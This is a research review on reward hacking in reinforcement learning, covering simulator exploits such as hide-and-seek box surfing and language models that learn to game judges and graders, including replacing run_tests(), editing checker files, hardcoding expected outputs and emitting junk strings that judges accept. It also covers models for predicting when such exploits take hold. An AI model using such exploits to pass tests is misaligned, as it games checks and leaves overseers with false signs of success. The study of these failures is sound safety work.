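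More recent work tries to forecast reward hacking from more than a model's size. *SimHack* (2026) defines onset as the point when half of the rollouts show reward hacking, and aims to predict it before training starts. The same initial policy can have very different onsets depending on its training prompts, their order, and settings such as the learning rate, so a forecast based on the starting model alone would miss these differences.

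### Flawed rewards are not bugs

Pan and colleagues' results bear only indirectly on environment exploits. In the COVID simulator, for example, the larger model did not exploit a bug. It imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low. It did badly on the true reward because imposing strict rules before the public sees many infections is politically damaging, and the proxy reward did not account for that damage.

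The glucose pair is even more debatable. The larger models lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency room visit at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. By that calculation, the larger models' treatment cost more overall. This result counts as a failure only because the true reward was cost. Laidlaw and colleagues later swapped the roles, making cost the proxy and the patient's health the true reward.

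A search also encounters flawed rewards differently from bugs. If a proxy reward gives too little weight to smooth movement, the error affects the score from the first rollout, and agents can gradually learn to exploit it. But a bug may have no effect until an agent does something very specific. More optimization could therefore make agents better at exploiting flawed rewards without making them much more likely to find a rare bug.

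The one real simulator bug in the study, the frozen plane in Riverraid, also gives little support to the strength view. True reward did not decline overall as models grew under the pair of rewards where the bug appeared. Larger models generally flew better, survived longer and scored more points.

### Hide-and-seek

The best evidence that long training uncovers faults in a simulator comes from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put two teams in a simulated space with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could move objects and lock them in place. At each time step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite score. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team earned points.

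The researchers used PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much a policy changes in each update. All the agents shared one network and learned by playing against each other (*self-play*). The researchers did not use a population of different policies or reward novelty.

After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the forts. The hiders needed only another 10 million games to learn to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and ride the box to the hiders' fort. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

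Agents could ride the boxes because they could push themselves in any direction even when they were not touching the ground. If an agent held the box it was standing on, the box moved with it. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected this. If they had stopped training at 200 million games, more than enough for the ramp defense to emerge, they would probably have missed it.

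The agents also found other faults. In early versions, the play area had no boundary, and Dharna and colleagues recount that hiders grabbed a wall and ran backward with it forever, which kept them out of sight. The researchers added walls around the area and a penalty for going too far outside. Hiders also learned a trick that took more precision, pushing a ramp into a corner at just the right angle so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

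These exploits show that a policy gradient method can find bugs in a simulator without a broad population. Baker and colleagues did not count bugs or train an evolutionary method on the same game, so their results don't establish whether the policy gradient method finds as many as a broader search would.

### What larger batches changed

Baker and colleagues also varied the batch size, the amount of experience used in each update of the network. The standard batch contained 64,000 chunks of ten consecutive time steps. With that batch and a network of 1.6 million parameters, the agents needed 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training, to learn the ramp defense. Halving the batch to 32,000 chunks hardly changed the number of games needed. According to OpenAI's post, agents trained with 16,000 or 8,000 chunks did not learn the defense within the number of games allowed.

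This is good evidence that too weak an optimizer can stop progress. But the ramp defense is a legitimate strategy, not an exploit, and Baker and colleagues did not report how batch size affects box surfing, which appeared much later. A run that cannot reach the ramp defense presumably will not reach surfing either, but we cannot infer from that whether even larger batches would uncover more bugs.

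The design of the game mattered as well as batch size. With the standard batch, agents reached all six stages when the researchers randomized the walls, even with one player per team and fixed box shapes. Without walls, they reached four stages when team sizes varied and two when each team had one player, and no run reached surfing. Removing walls changes which strategies are useful as well as how varied the games are, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. But it does show that the same optimizer can find an exploit in one version of a game and miss it in another.

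The researchers saw a similar effect in a game where hiders had to protect food. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while they were frozen and trapped them behind boxes. This is arguably an environment exploit, since the freeze was designed to keep the seekers from moving on their own but still let other agents push them.

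The trick took about 70 billion samples to emerge when hiders lost points for standing near the outer walls after the preparation phase. Without that penalty, it took 35 billion. When the penalty applied throughout the game, a variant took 140 billion. A small change to the rules changed the amount of training needed by a factor of four, so it would be hard to say in general how much optimization it takes to find an exploit, even for a single simulator and algorithm.

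### Self-play also changes what agents try

The task changed during training, so the long wait for box surfing was not simply an effect of training time. Seekers had little reason to surf while they could still move the ramps. Once the hiders locked the ramps away, surfing gave the seekers a way back into the forts. Each team's improvements gave the other a new problem to solve, so self-play widened the range of behavior the agents tried.

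To separate the two effects, researchers could freeze the hiders once they had learned to lock the ramps, then train seekers against them for different lengths of time. If the seekers still learned to surf after long training, that would support the view that stronger optimization uncovers more exploits. If they learned it only against hiders that kept changing, that would suggest breadth contributed more.

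Baker and colleagues compared self-play with a more direct way of encouraging variety, in which agents earned rewards for reaching states they had rarely visited. These agents moved the boxes a lot when the reward counted only box positions, but much less when it counted everything they could observe. The researchers concluded that competition works better in complex environments. However, they measured movement and useful skills, so the comparison does not show which method finds more exploits.

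### How much skill did the StarCraft exploits need?

Some exploits seem to need much more skill than others, judging by Dharna and colleagues' accounts of the two StarCraft exploits, farming shields and running out of the controlled area.

Farming shields takes careful timing, which a stronger optimizer should be better at learning. But even a weak optimizer might learn to leave the area, because walking away is much easier to learn than coordinating an army in which a separate agent controls each unit. A weak optimizer might even be more likely than a strong one to settle on leaving, because it would have trouble winning battles any other way.

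The exploits also arose under different rewards. Extra points for damage encouraged shield farming, but agents left the controlled area in experiments without those points. Removing a flawed reward for intermediate progress can therefore fix one problem while leaving an environment exploit in place. Neither account compares shorter and longer training, so these cases cannot show how the risk of either exploit changes with optimization strength.

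### Better tuning, and more attempts

Better training settings can also make optimization stronger. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used an automated search to choose the settings for agents that learn a model of their environment. The settings it found worked significantly better than those chosen by human experts. According to Skalse and colleagues, an agent tuned this way learned to cartwheel on Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running robot, and exceeded previous performance by so much that it broke the simulator.

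This result supports the strength view more directly than Pan and colleagues' flawed rewards do, because better optimization on a familiar task exposed a limit of the simulator itself. But an automated search for settings tries many versions of the training process, which makes the search broader as well as stronger. The cartwheel could have come from one unusual configuration rather than from better optimization in general.

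Longer training has a similar problem, because it gives an agent both more practice and more chances to get lucky. In hide-and-seek, about 270 million games passed between the ramp defense and box surfing. The seekers may have needed that time to become skilled enough to surf, or they may have been able to surf much earlier but done it too rarely for training to reinforce it. Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes moved in each game. This shows roughly when surfing became common, but not when a seeker first did it by accident or how often it worked before the others learned it.

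## The case that sampling and reward decide which exploit is learned

Researchers can measure how often a language model produces an exploit before training by sampling thousands of answers and counting the exploits among them. Several groups did this in 2026, and their experiments suggest that a model learns an exploit when it already produces it sometimes, the grader accepts it, and honest answers earn little reward.

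### Predicting which exploit comes first

The most direct test comes from Lyu and colleagues, who tried to predict which exploit a policy would learn before they trained it. They first chose one string for each of the 14 kinds of junk answer, such as "{" or "Thought process:", and gave each string to seven judges as the answer to 471 mathematics problems. One judge never accepted any string on more than 0.4% of problems. Another accepted "{" on 84.7% of them but almost never accepted the other strings.

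Before any fine-tuning, the policy gave junk answers in 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if a judge had accepted every one, a training step with 256 answers would have produced about 0.03 rewarded exploits, and each run lasted only 300 steps. To make junk answers more common, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with junk strings. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares among the strings across three versions of the policy. They could then test a judge on the same strings at three different propensities and separate the effect of propensity from the effect of acceptance.

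An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure before training. That exploit had the highest acceptance rate from the judge in 6 of the 12 runs and the highest propensity (how often the policy produced it) in 2. In 5 runs, it had neither.

Six further runs tested how often the policy produced a string against how often the judge accepted it, with only two strings planted in each policy. In one run, the policy produced "{" in 2.5% of its answers and the judge accepted it 69% of the time, while "Thought process:" appeared in 0.7% of answers and was accepted 86% of the time. This gave "{" an exposure of 4.3 rewarded answers per step, compared with 1.5 for "Thought process:", and the policy learned "{". In another run, the policy produced fake system messages more often than empty claims of correctness, but the judge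 accepted the claims at three times the rate, and the policy learned to make the claims. In all six runs, the policy learned the string with the higher exposure.

Acceptance rate alone is nearly as good as exposure at the easier task of separating strings that took hold from those that did not. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen string that took hold had a higher exposure than one that did not about 97% of the time, and a higher acceptance rate about 94% of the time. So testing the judge is enough to find most of the dangerous strings, but propensity matters more for predicting which of them will win.

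### From exposure to onset

Suppose a policy produces 256 answers per step, 1% of them are a particular junk answer, and the judge accepts that answer 90% of the time. The exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.9, or about 2.3 rewarded exploits per step. If the exploit takes hold after 500 rewards, a number within the range Lyu and colleagues observed, this will take about 217 steps if the exposure stays constant.

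It will usually need fewer, because each reward makes the exploit a little more likely. In the main runs, the winning exploits collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting rate. The researchers fitted a curve to the 12 first onsets, which for an exposure of x gives an onset of roughly

281 / x^1.03

steps. For an exposure of 2.3, that is about 119 steps. Because the exponent is so close to 1, doubling the exposure roughly halves the time to onset. The researchers recorded forecasts from this curve before training the later runs, and all nine onsets for which they had named the right exploit fell within the forecast range. The ranges were wide, though. One forecast of 82 steps had a range of 44 to 153.

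No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. That threshold applies only to one training recipe, as a case with no planting shows. *Steering RL Training* describes an environment in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, solved LeetCode programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. A loophole let the model replace the real run_tests() with its own version.

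Before training, the model exploited this loophole or tried to in only 0.09% of its answers. With 256 answers per step, that gives an exposure of at most 0.23. On the curve from Lyu and colleagues, this corresponds to an onset at around 1,300 steps. But in every run without a countermeasure, exploits outnumbered correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps. One likely reason is that the learning rate was 70 times as high, so each reward may have changed the policy much more. The two experiments also differ in model, task and the definition of onset. Within a run, exploits with higher exposure may still be learned sooner, but the number of rewards it takes to learn an exploit clearly varies between training recipes.

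### How rare can an exploit be?

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tests rarity more cleanly. The company, which trains open AI models, asked a model with one billion parameters to write a story about an ancient forest, and added a hidden reward for using a particular word. This is a deliberately flawed reward and not a bug. But the grader never misses the word, so the experiment isolates the effect of propensity. Each word had its own training run of 100 steps, with 128 stories per step:

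| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half of the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The words took over in the order that exposure predicts, but the time they took fell more slowly than in inverse proportion to exposure. "Forgotten" was five times as common as "midnight" at the start but took over only 1.6 times as fast. This would be expected if a word's share grew by a constant factor at each step, because the time to reach one half would then depend on the logarithm of the starting share. Here, each doubling of the starting share shortened that time by about three steps. Lyu and colleagues set a much lower threshold, a rise of five percentage points, so their onset times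 depend more on the starting rate and less on the growth that follows.

The data don't cover exploits rare enough to support Prime Intellect's conclusion that there is no rarity at which an exploit is safe. Even "Tuesday" should have appeared about once every five steps at its starting rate, or 20 times in the whole run. An exploit with a propensity of one in a million would probably not have appeared at all in the run's 12,800 stories. The lowest rates are also uncertain. All six percentages in the table match whole numbers of stories out of 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may be based on a single story.

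Rare exploits are also easy to miss in an audit. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from each policy on each set of problems, enough to find every exploit that could win under their recipe. The same audit of the LeetCode model would have found only three or four attempts to replace run_tests(), and perhaps none in an unlucky sample, even though that exploit later dominated training.

### Why honest work can hold an exploit back

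In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight tries. They ran 12 matched pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty. An exploit took hold on the hard problems in 7 pairs and on the easy problems in none, even though some junk strings had exposures of up to 9.4 on the easy problems.

GRPO scores each answer against its group, so whether training reinforces an exploit depends on how its acceptance rate compares with the average. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. Training therefore makes a junk string that the judge accepts 60% of the time more common on the hard problems, where it does much better than average, and rarer on the easy ones, where it does slightly worse.

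Even a string that the judge always accepts gains less on easy problems. In a group of eight, an accepted answer gets a weight of √(7(1 − q)/8q), where q is the share of answers that the judge accepts. This weight is 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy ones. The hard problems also came from a different mix of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast, but the gap in weights remained among problems from a single source.

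This comparison with the average also explains a failed prediction. The researchers repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one string, as if a developer had patched it. In three of them, the string with the highest exposure became the next winner. In the fourth, that string had an acceptance rate of only 30%, against an average of 26% for all answers, and it never spread. In the two runs where the rule rejected the original winner, another exploit took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had.

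Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for when exploits displace honest work. Let q now be the share of accepted answers that are exploits. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in which to change the policy's parameters so as to raise the log-probability of exploits, of correct answers and of rejected answers. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, q grows whenever

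(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term depends on what the policy learns from honest successes. It is negative if the changes that make correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones also make exploits less likely relative to correct ones. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q because more of the reward then comes from exploits. Suppose the first term is −0.02 and ‖s_H − s_G‖² is 1. An exploit that makes up 1% of accepted answers will shrink, while one that makes up 3% will grow, which increases the second term further. Both terms change during training, so a shrinking exploit may later start to grow.

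The theory does not account for how exploits are discovered. Under an exact gradient, even an exploit with a propensity of one in a billion affects the policy slightly. In a real run with a few hundred rollouts per step, the exploit has no effect until the policy happens to produce it.

Prime Intellect found a more complicated effect of difficulty. In another set of runs, the model wrote short texts that had to satisfy a list of checks, such as using no commas, and it received a hidden reward for using the word "silver". The word became dominant in 38 steps when a text had to pass every check to earn the visible reward, which almost never happened. It took 58 steps when the visible reward was the average over all the checks, and 77 when it was the average over seven of them. These three results agree with Lyu and colleagues, because the exploit spread more slowly when the model could earn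 visible reward by satisfying the checks. But "silver" also became dominant fairly quickly, in 47 steps, when only the easiest check counted, which the model always passed.

The two experiments probably gave different results on easy tasks because their exploits earn reward differently. A junk answer replaces an honest answer, so it gains little when honest answers already earn full marks. The word "silver" earns a bonus on top of the visible reward, so when every text gets full marks on the checks, only that word can raise the score. Most environment exploits in programming tasks replace honest answers, since a program that overwrites its tests does not need to solve the problem. But easy tasks may offer no protection where an exploit can add to an honest score.

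Task difficulty can also affect a model's propensity to exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five existing models, without further training, in text games with planted loopholes. Most of the models used the loopholes more often as the tasks got harder. A hard task may therefore increase both how often a model tries an exploit and how much it gains when the exploit succeeds.

### Models that hardly learned to exploit

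If propensity matters this much, some models should fail to learn exploits that are plainly available. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI reports such a failure in *Investigating reward hacking*. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader. Some exploits required only a certain string in a comment, and others required the program to alter its own test inputs. Each problem contained a hint that a model could use to work out the exploit.

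The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems. They varied the training settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts per problem, but the models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. In one run, measured exploitation rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that rise came from honest but buggy attempts that a weak grader accepted.

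A follow-up experiment suggests that the models lacked the propensity to use exploits more than the ability. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%.

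Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found a similar pattern. Models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but they could also edit the file that checked the answer or the file that set the problem. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to edit either file as an exploit. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to be exploits, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two of the six, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached exploit rates of 80% to 90% during training. Llama 3.1 8B still did not learn to exploit the task, so a few examples do not raise every model's propensity enough.

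Those examples also influenced which exploit a model learned. Qwen2.5-7B, which had been trained on them, almost always replaced the checking function with one that returned "true". Qwen2.5-3B, which had been trained with reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to match an expression it could already produce. Both models could have used either exploit. The models also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the examples, but the difference in exploits is hard to explain by optimization strength alone.

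Khalifa and colleagues tested the effect of the share of exploits among the fine-tuning examples by fixing the total at 2,000 and making 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. In all three small models they tested, exploitation started latest with the 5% share. The exploitation rate in Llama 3.2 3B eventually reached about 80% with every share, but in the two Qwen models the 5% share also led to a lower final rate.

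EleutherAI later used a different method to make Qwen3-8B more prone to exploits, training it on about 73,000 documents about reward hacking (model page for *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*). Nearly 3,000 of them described the exploits in EleutherAI's own problem set. This training raised the model's success rate from 0.9% to 2.1% when the prompt asked for exploits. Most of the extra successes were of the three kinds that the original model favored, although the documents described others too. Reinforcement learning then led the model to exploit nearly every problem within tens of steps when many of the training problems allowed those three kinds, but not when few did.

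This fits the exposure formula well. If only a tenth of the problems accept an exploit, the average acceptance rate falls by a factor of ten, and so does the exposure. But the document training also cut the share of problems that the model solved honestly from 15.3% to 7.9%. The exploits may therefore have spread partly because there were fewer honest solutions to compete with them.

Larger models can find exploits without any planting. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from Moonshot, in a varied set of exploitable programming environments. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily through ordinary sampling. In one environment, GPT-OSS most often overwrote the tests or read the expected outputs from a file, while Kimi most often hardcoded the expected outputs. Kimi's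 training was less successful overall, which the researchers attribute to its lower starting propensity to exploit and to their difficulty finding good training settings for it. The experiment cannot separate these two causes.

### Early exploits may be accidents

A policy does not need to intend an exploit in order to be rewarded for one. EleutherAI looked for signs of intent in a second study, which followed GPT-OSS 20B as it learned to exploit graders. The researchers took successful exploits from different points in training and searched the model's written reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass":

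| Training checkpoint | Successful exploits | Reasoning with no such word | Typical position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

Most of the early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce code the grader wrongly accepted. Later, the model usually wrote about exploiting the grader before doing so. The simplest exploits also tended to appear first. At the first checkpoint, about 10,000 attempts produced two exploits, one of which needed only a magic string in a comment. Four kinds of exploit that mostly needed more elaborate code first appeared at checkpoint 25 or later.

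This is indirect evidence that training can pick up an exploit from chance successes. The researchers taught the model with examples of exploits rather than with rewards, because using examples took fewer resources and was more predictable. The first row of the table also rests on only four exploits, and a model can reason about an exploit without using any of the listed words.

Early exploits are hard to estimate the rate of because most are accidental. EleutherAI tried to avoid sampling millions of answers by starting the model off with a few words of reasoning that made an exploit more likely, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. At the first checkpoint, this method gave an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, while plain sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were too low by a factor of several hundred to 100,000, because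 the method was designed to find deliberate exploits and most exploits at that stage were not deliberate. The rise in the estimates over training did help predict which kinds of exploit would become common, but most of the negative cases in that test came from models that had never seen an exploit.

### Getting stuck on the first strategy that pays

Propensity matters for honest strategies too, because training cannot move a policy from an exploit to a better strategy that the policy never tries. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, argue that small language models settle on exploits for this reason. They turned a set of simple grid games into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them.

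In Boat Race, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a track, and it earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models instead learned to step back and forth over one arrow. The larger ones earned about 22 points this way and made almost no progress around the track. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models never sampled the policy of completing laps, so training could not reinforce it.

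But sampling a lap probably would not have helped, because the proxy reward gave laps little advantage over the exploit. A much larger model that completed laps without any training earned about 24 points, hardly more than the exploit earned.

Island Navigation, another of the games, gives clearer evidence that models can get stuck on a poor strategy. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, and it loses a point at every step. The smaller models learned to walk straight into the water, which ended the game quickly and lost fewer points than wandering around. Reaching the goal was worth about 45 points, and one of the 14-billion-parameter models learned to do so, but the others kept walking into the water.

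Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways to make the models explore. Prompting the model to question the obvious move delayed the shortcut in one game but did not prevent it. A small bonus for randomness in word choice had no visible effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times as large made the output incoherent. This randomness varies individual words, but to find another strategy the model would have to follow an unusual plan for many moves in a row. Evolution strategies and novelty search vary whole rollouts, so they might do better, but the study did not test them.

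Exposure predicts which exploit a policy learns first, but acceptance has more influence later in training. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues planted a common string and a less common one that the judge accepted more often. In three of them, the policy learned the common string first and later replaced it with the other. Once the first exploit appears in most of a group's answers, the group's average acceptance rate rises to match that exploit's. Only a string that the judge accepts even more often can then beat the average, and only if the policy still produces it. In the fourth run, the policy had already stopped producing the better string, and the first exploit stayed.

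### Why the starting rate does not fix the onset

The main objection to this view is that a policy's starting rate of exploitation poorly predicts when exploitation will take over. In *SimHack*, Junwei Deng, Alex Bie and Natalia Ponomareva analyzed 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In 305 runs, the environment had the run_tests() loophole from *Steering RL Training*. Some policies that started out exploiting the loophole more often than others took much longer to reach the point where half of their rollouts were exploits.

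Deng, Bie and Ponomareva compared four ordinary orderings of the training problems with four designed to delay exploitation. The starting policy and the set of problems were the same, so the average starting rate was too. Exploitation began 96.6% later on average with the orderings designed to delay it. It tended to begin earlier when easy problems came first. The researchers suggest that the hard problems are then concentrated late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploits.

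More rollouts per problem also made onset earlier, as exposure predicts. With 64 rollouts per problem instead of 16, a policy with the same propensity collects four times as many rewarded exploits per step. The effect of ordering is harder to capture in one starting number, because it depends on which problems come up together, how many honest successes they produce, and how much an exploit learned on one problem carries over to others.

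The researchers built a simulator to account for all this. It does not model the neural network. It tracks only the probability that the policy will respond to each training problem with a correct solution, an exploit or something else:

1. **Measure the starting point.** Sample the untrained policy up to 1,024 times on each problem to estimate the three probabilities.
2. **Draw a batch.** Take the problems that the planned ordering assigns to the next training step, and draw the planned number of imaginary rollouts for each from its current probabilities.
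3. **Compare the rewards.** Give each imaginary rollout the weight that GRPO would give it among the rollouts for the same problem. If one of 16 rollouts is an exploit and the rest fail, the exploit gets a weight of nearly 4. If eight others are correct, it gets less than 1.
4. **Spread the effect.** Use the weights to shift the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch. Learned numbers determine how strongly an exploit or a correct solution on one problem affects each of the others. Part of the shift depends on how far training has already moved a problem's probabilities, and part does not.
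5. **Smooth and repeat.** Blend the shift with those from earlier steps, scale it by the planned learning rate, and go back to step 2 with the new probabilities.
6. **Find the onset.** Record the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are exploits. Run the whole simulation 100 times to get a range of onsets and their median.

The researchers adjusted the numbers in step 4 until the simulator's probabilities matched the behavior in ten real training runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model as closely as possible. They then forecast the results of eight recipes for training the 4-billion-parameter model. The recipes differed in learning rate, problem order and rollouts per problem.

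The simulated median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Forecasts from five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5%, which shows how much onset varies by chance. The simulator's average error may be slightly too low because it includes one recipe for which both methods had an error of exactly zero. In that recipe, exploitation probably never took over, so every run counted as reaching onset at the final step. Without it, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

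These results count against using the starting rate alone, but are compatible with the ranking by exposure. Lyu and colleagues compared exploits within the same run, with the same problems, learning rate and competition from honest solutions, whereas *SimHack* compares runs in which those things differ. In *SimHack*'s simulator, too, a policy samples an exploit, gets a reward and becomes more likely to repeat it.

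The simulator can forecast only exploits that researchers already know how to detect, on problems that appeared in the earlier runs. If the initial samples for a problem contain no exploits, the researchers assign exploits a small positive probability, because the calculation does not work with zero. They therefore assume that the policy can find the exploit, which is uncertain when the bug is unknown.

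### How breadth and strength change exposure

An exploit's exposure is N × p × a, where N is the number of rollouts per step, p is the exploit's propensity and a is its acceptance rate. More compute can raise N, which increases every exploit's exposure by the same factor, so onset comes earlier but the same exploit still comes first. Longer training doesn't change the starting exposure, but it gives rarer exploits time to collect enough rewards to be learned. If onset time is inversely proportional to exposure, an exploit with a tenth of the exposure needs ten times as many steps, unless another exploit or honest work crowds it out first.

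A larger model or finer control over actions mainly changes p. It can raise p above zero for a difficult exploit, which increasing N cannot do, and it can change the order in which exploits appear. But a stronger model may also solve more problems honestly, which weakens the reinforcement each rewarded exploit receives. It could therefore be more or less likely to learn any given exploit.

Breadth also works through p, by changing how propensity is spread among policies. Suppose that 100 policies have an average propensity of 0.01% for some exploit, that the grader accepts it 90% of the time, and that each policy trains separately with 256 rollouts per step. If all 100 policies have the same propensity, each has an exposure of about 0.02 and would need more than 20,000 steps to reach 500 rewards. If one policy has a propensity of 1% and the others have none, that policy has an exposure of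 2.3 and reaches 500 rewards in about 217 steps. A single run would have only a 1% chance of starting from that policy.

Training the policies separately matters in this example because an evolution strategy pools the results of all its copies into one update. It would mix the rewards of the one policy that produces the exploit with the results of the 99 that never do.

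## Do different optimizers find different bugs on the same budget?

To compare a broad search fairly with a narrow one, researchers would run both with the same environment, reward, starting policies and number of rollouts. They would repeat each search with different random seeds and count distinct bugs, because a search can hit one bug thousands of times. They would also record when each search first triggers a bug and when it starts repeating that bug for reward.

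None of the comparisons below does all of this. The closest come from video game testing, where studios want software agents to find bugs before players do. Some research with a similar name looks for faults in the agent rather than the environment. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, uses quality-diversity search to find varied situations in which a trained agent fails.

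### Five testers and 76 real bugs

*Wuji* (Zheng, Xie et al., 2019) combines evolution with reinforcement learning. It starts with a population of random policies. Reinforcement learning makes the policies better at winning, and evolution favors those that win or explore more of the game. Winning matters because an agent can reach many bugs only after completing a difficult task. Wuji found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games.

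Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *GBGallery*, later compared Wuji with four other testers on five commercial games from the Chinese company NetEase. They took 76 real bugs from the company's records, put them back into the games, and added automatic checks that detect when an agent triggers one. The other testers were:

- random play
- DQN, which estimates the future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate
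- A2C, a policy gradient method in which a second network judges the policy's actions, and which also serves as the reinforcement learning part of Wuji
- A2C with curiosity, which adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

Each tester had 12 hours per game, and the researchers repeated every test five times. Converted from percentages, the average numbers of distinct bugs per run were:

| Game (bugs in it) | Random | DQN | A2C | A2C with curiosity | Wuji |
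|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever Basketball (21) | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Justice Online (11) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| A Chinese Ghost Story (9) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Tower Defense (24) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Tank (11) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| All five (76) | 11.4 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 17.6 |

Curiosity raised A2C's total from 12.6 to 17.2 bugs and helped on every game. This is fairly good evidence that broader search finds more bugs, because the two testers used the same algorithm for the same time and differed mainly in the reward for unfamiliar states.

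The table is much weaker evidence that populations find more bugs. Wuji found five more bugs than plain A2C, but it added both a population and an exploration goal, so either could explain the gain. A single policy with curiosity found only 0.4 fewer bugs than Wuji, a difference that could easily be chance with five runs per game. Similarly, in maze experiments with novelty search, a varied population did poorly until the search rewarded new behavior.

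Li and colleagues also measured breadth directly by dividing each game's possible states into cells and calculating the share that each tester visited. A2C with curiosity averaged 52% and Wuji 50%, while the other three averaged between 42% and 45%. On four of the games, the correlation between the share of states visited and the number of bugs found was between 0.65 and 0.83. It was only 0.20 on Tower Defense, where Wuji visited the fewest states but found the second-most bugs. Visiting more states seems to help, but which states a tester visits also matters.

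The testers had equal time but not necessarily equal numbers of rollouts. Random play has no network to train, so it may have completed more games in 12 hours. This probably did not change the results much, because Li and colleagues found in longer runs that the results were stable after 12 hours.

### Bugs that only random play found

The five testers together found 40 of the 76 bugs across all their runs. That is more than twice Wuji's average, but it took 25 runs per game. Twenty-five runs of Wuji combined might also have found many more bugs than a single run.

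Li and colleagues list which testers found each bug in Tower Defense, where players build towers to stop attacking monsters. Over five runs each, random play found 6 of the 24 bugs, DQN and A2C found 7 each, Wuji found 8, and A2C with curiosity found 9. All five found the same four easy bugs. Their combined runs found 13 bugs, four more than A2C with curiosity found alone.

Two of these four bugs appeared only in random play. Both required the player to destroy all of their own towers, after which the game showed the wrong attack strength or tower level. Building towers earned reward and destroying them lost it, so the learning agents had a reason to avoid triggering these bugs. Only Wuji found a skill that did nothing when used. Players could use that skill only in the last 45 seconds of a game, so an agent had to survive until then to find the bug.

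Random play also found four bugs in Justice Online that no other tester found. An agent could reach them only by putting off a task it was able to complete. The learning agents tended to finish the task first because finishing it gave a high reward.

Some of these apparent specialties may be luck. Suppose that every tester has the same 10% chance of finding a certain bug in one run. Over five runs, each tester has a 41% chance of finding it at least once. The chance that exactly one of the five testers finds it is then

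5 × 0.41 × 0.59⁴ ≈ 25%

So a quarter of such bugs would appear to be ones that only one tester could find, even though all five were equally likely to find them. The tower bugs are more convincing than a count of unique finds because the reward explains why the learning agents missed them.

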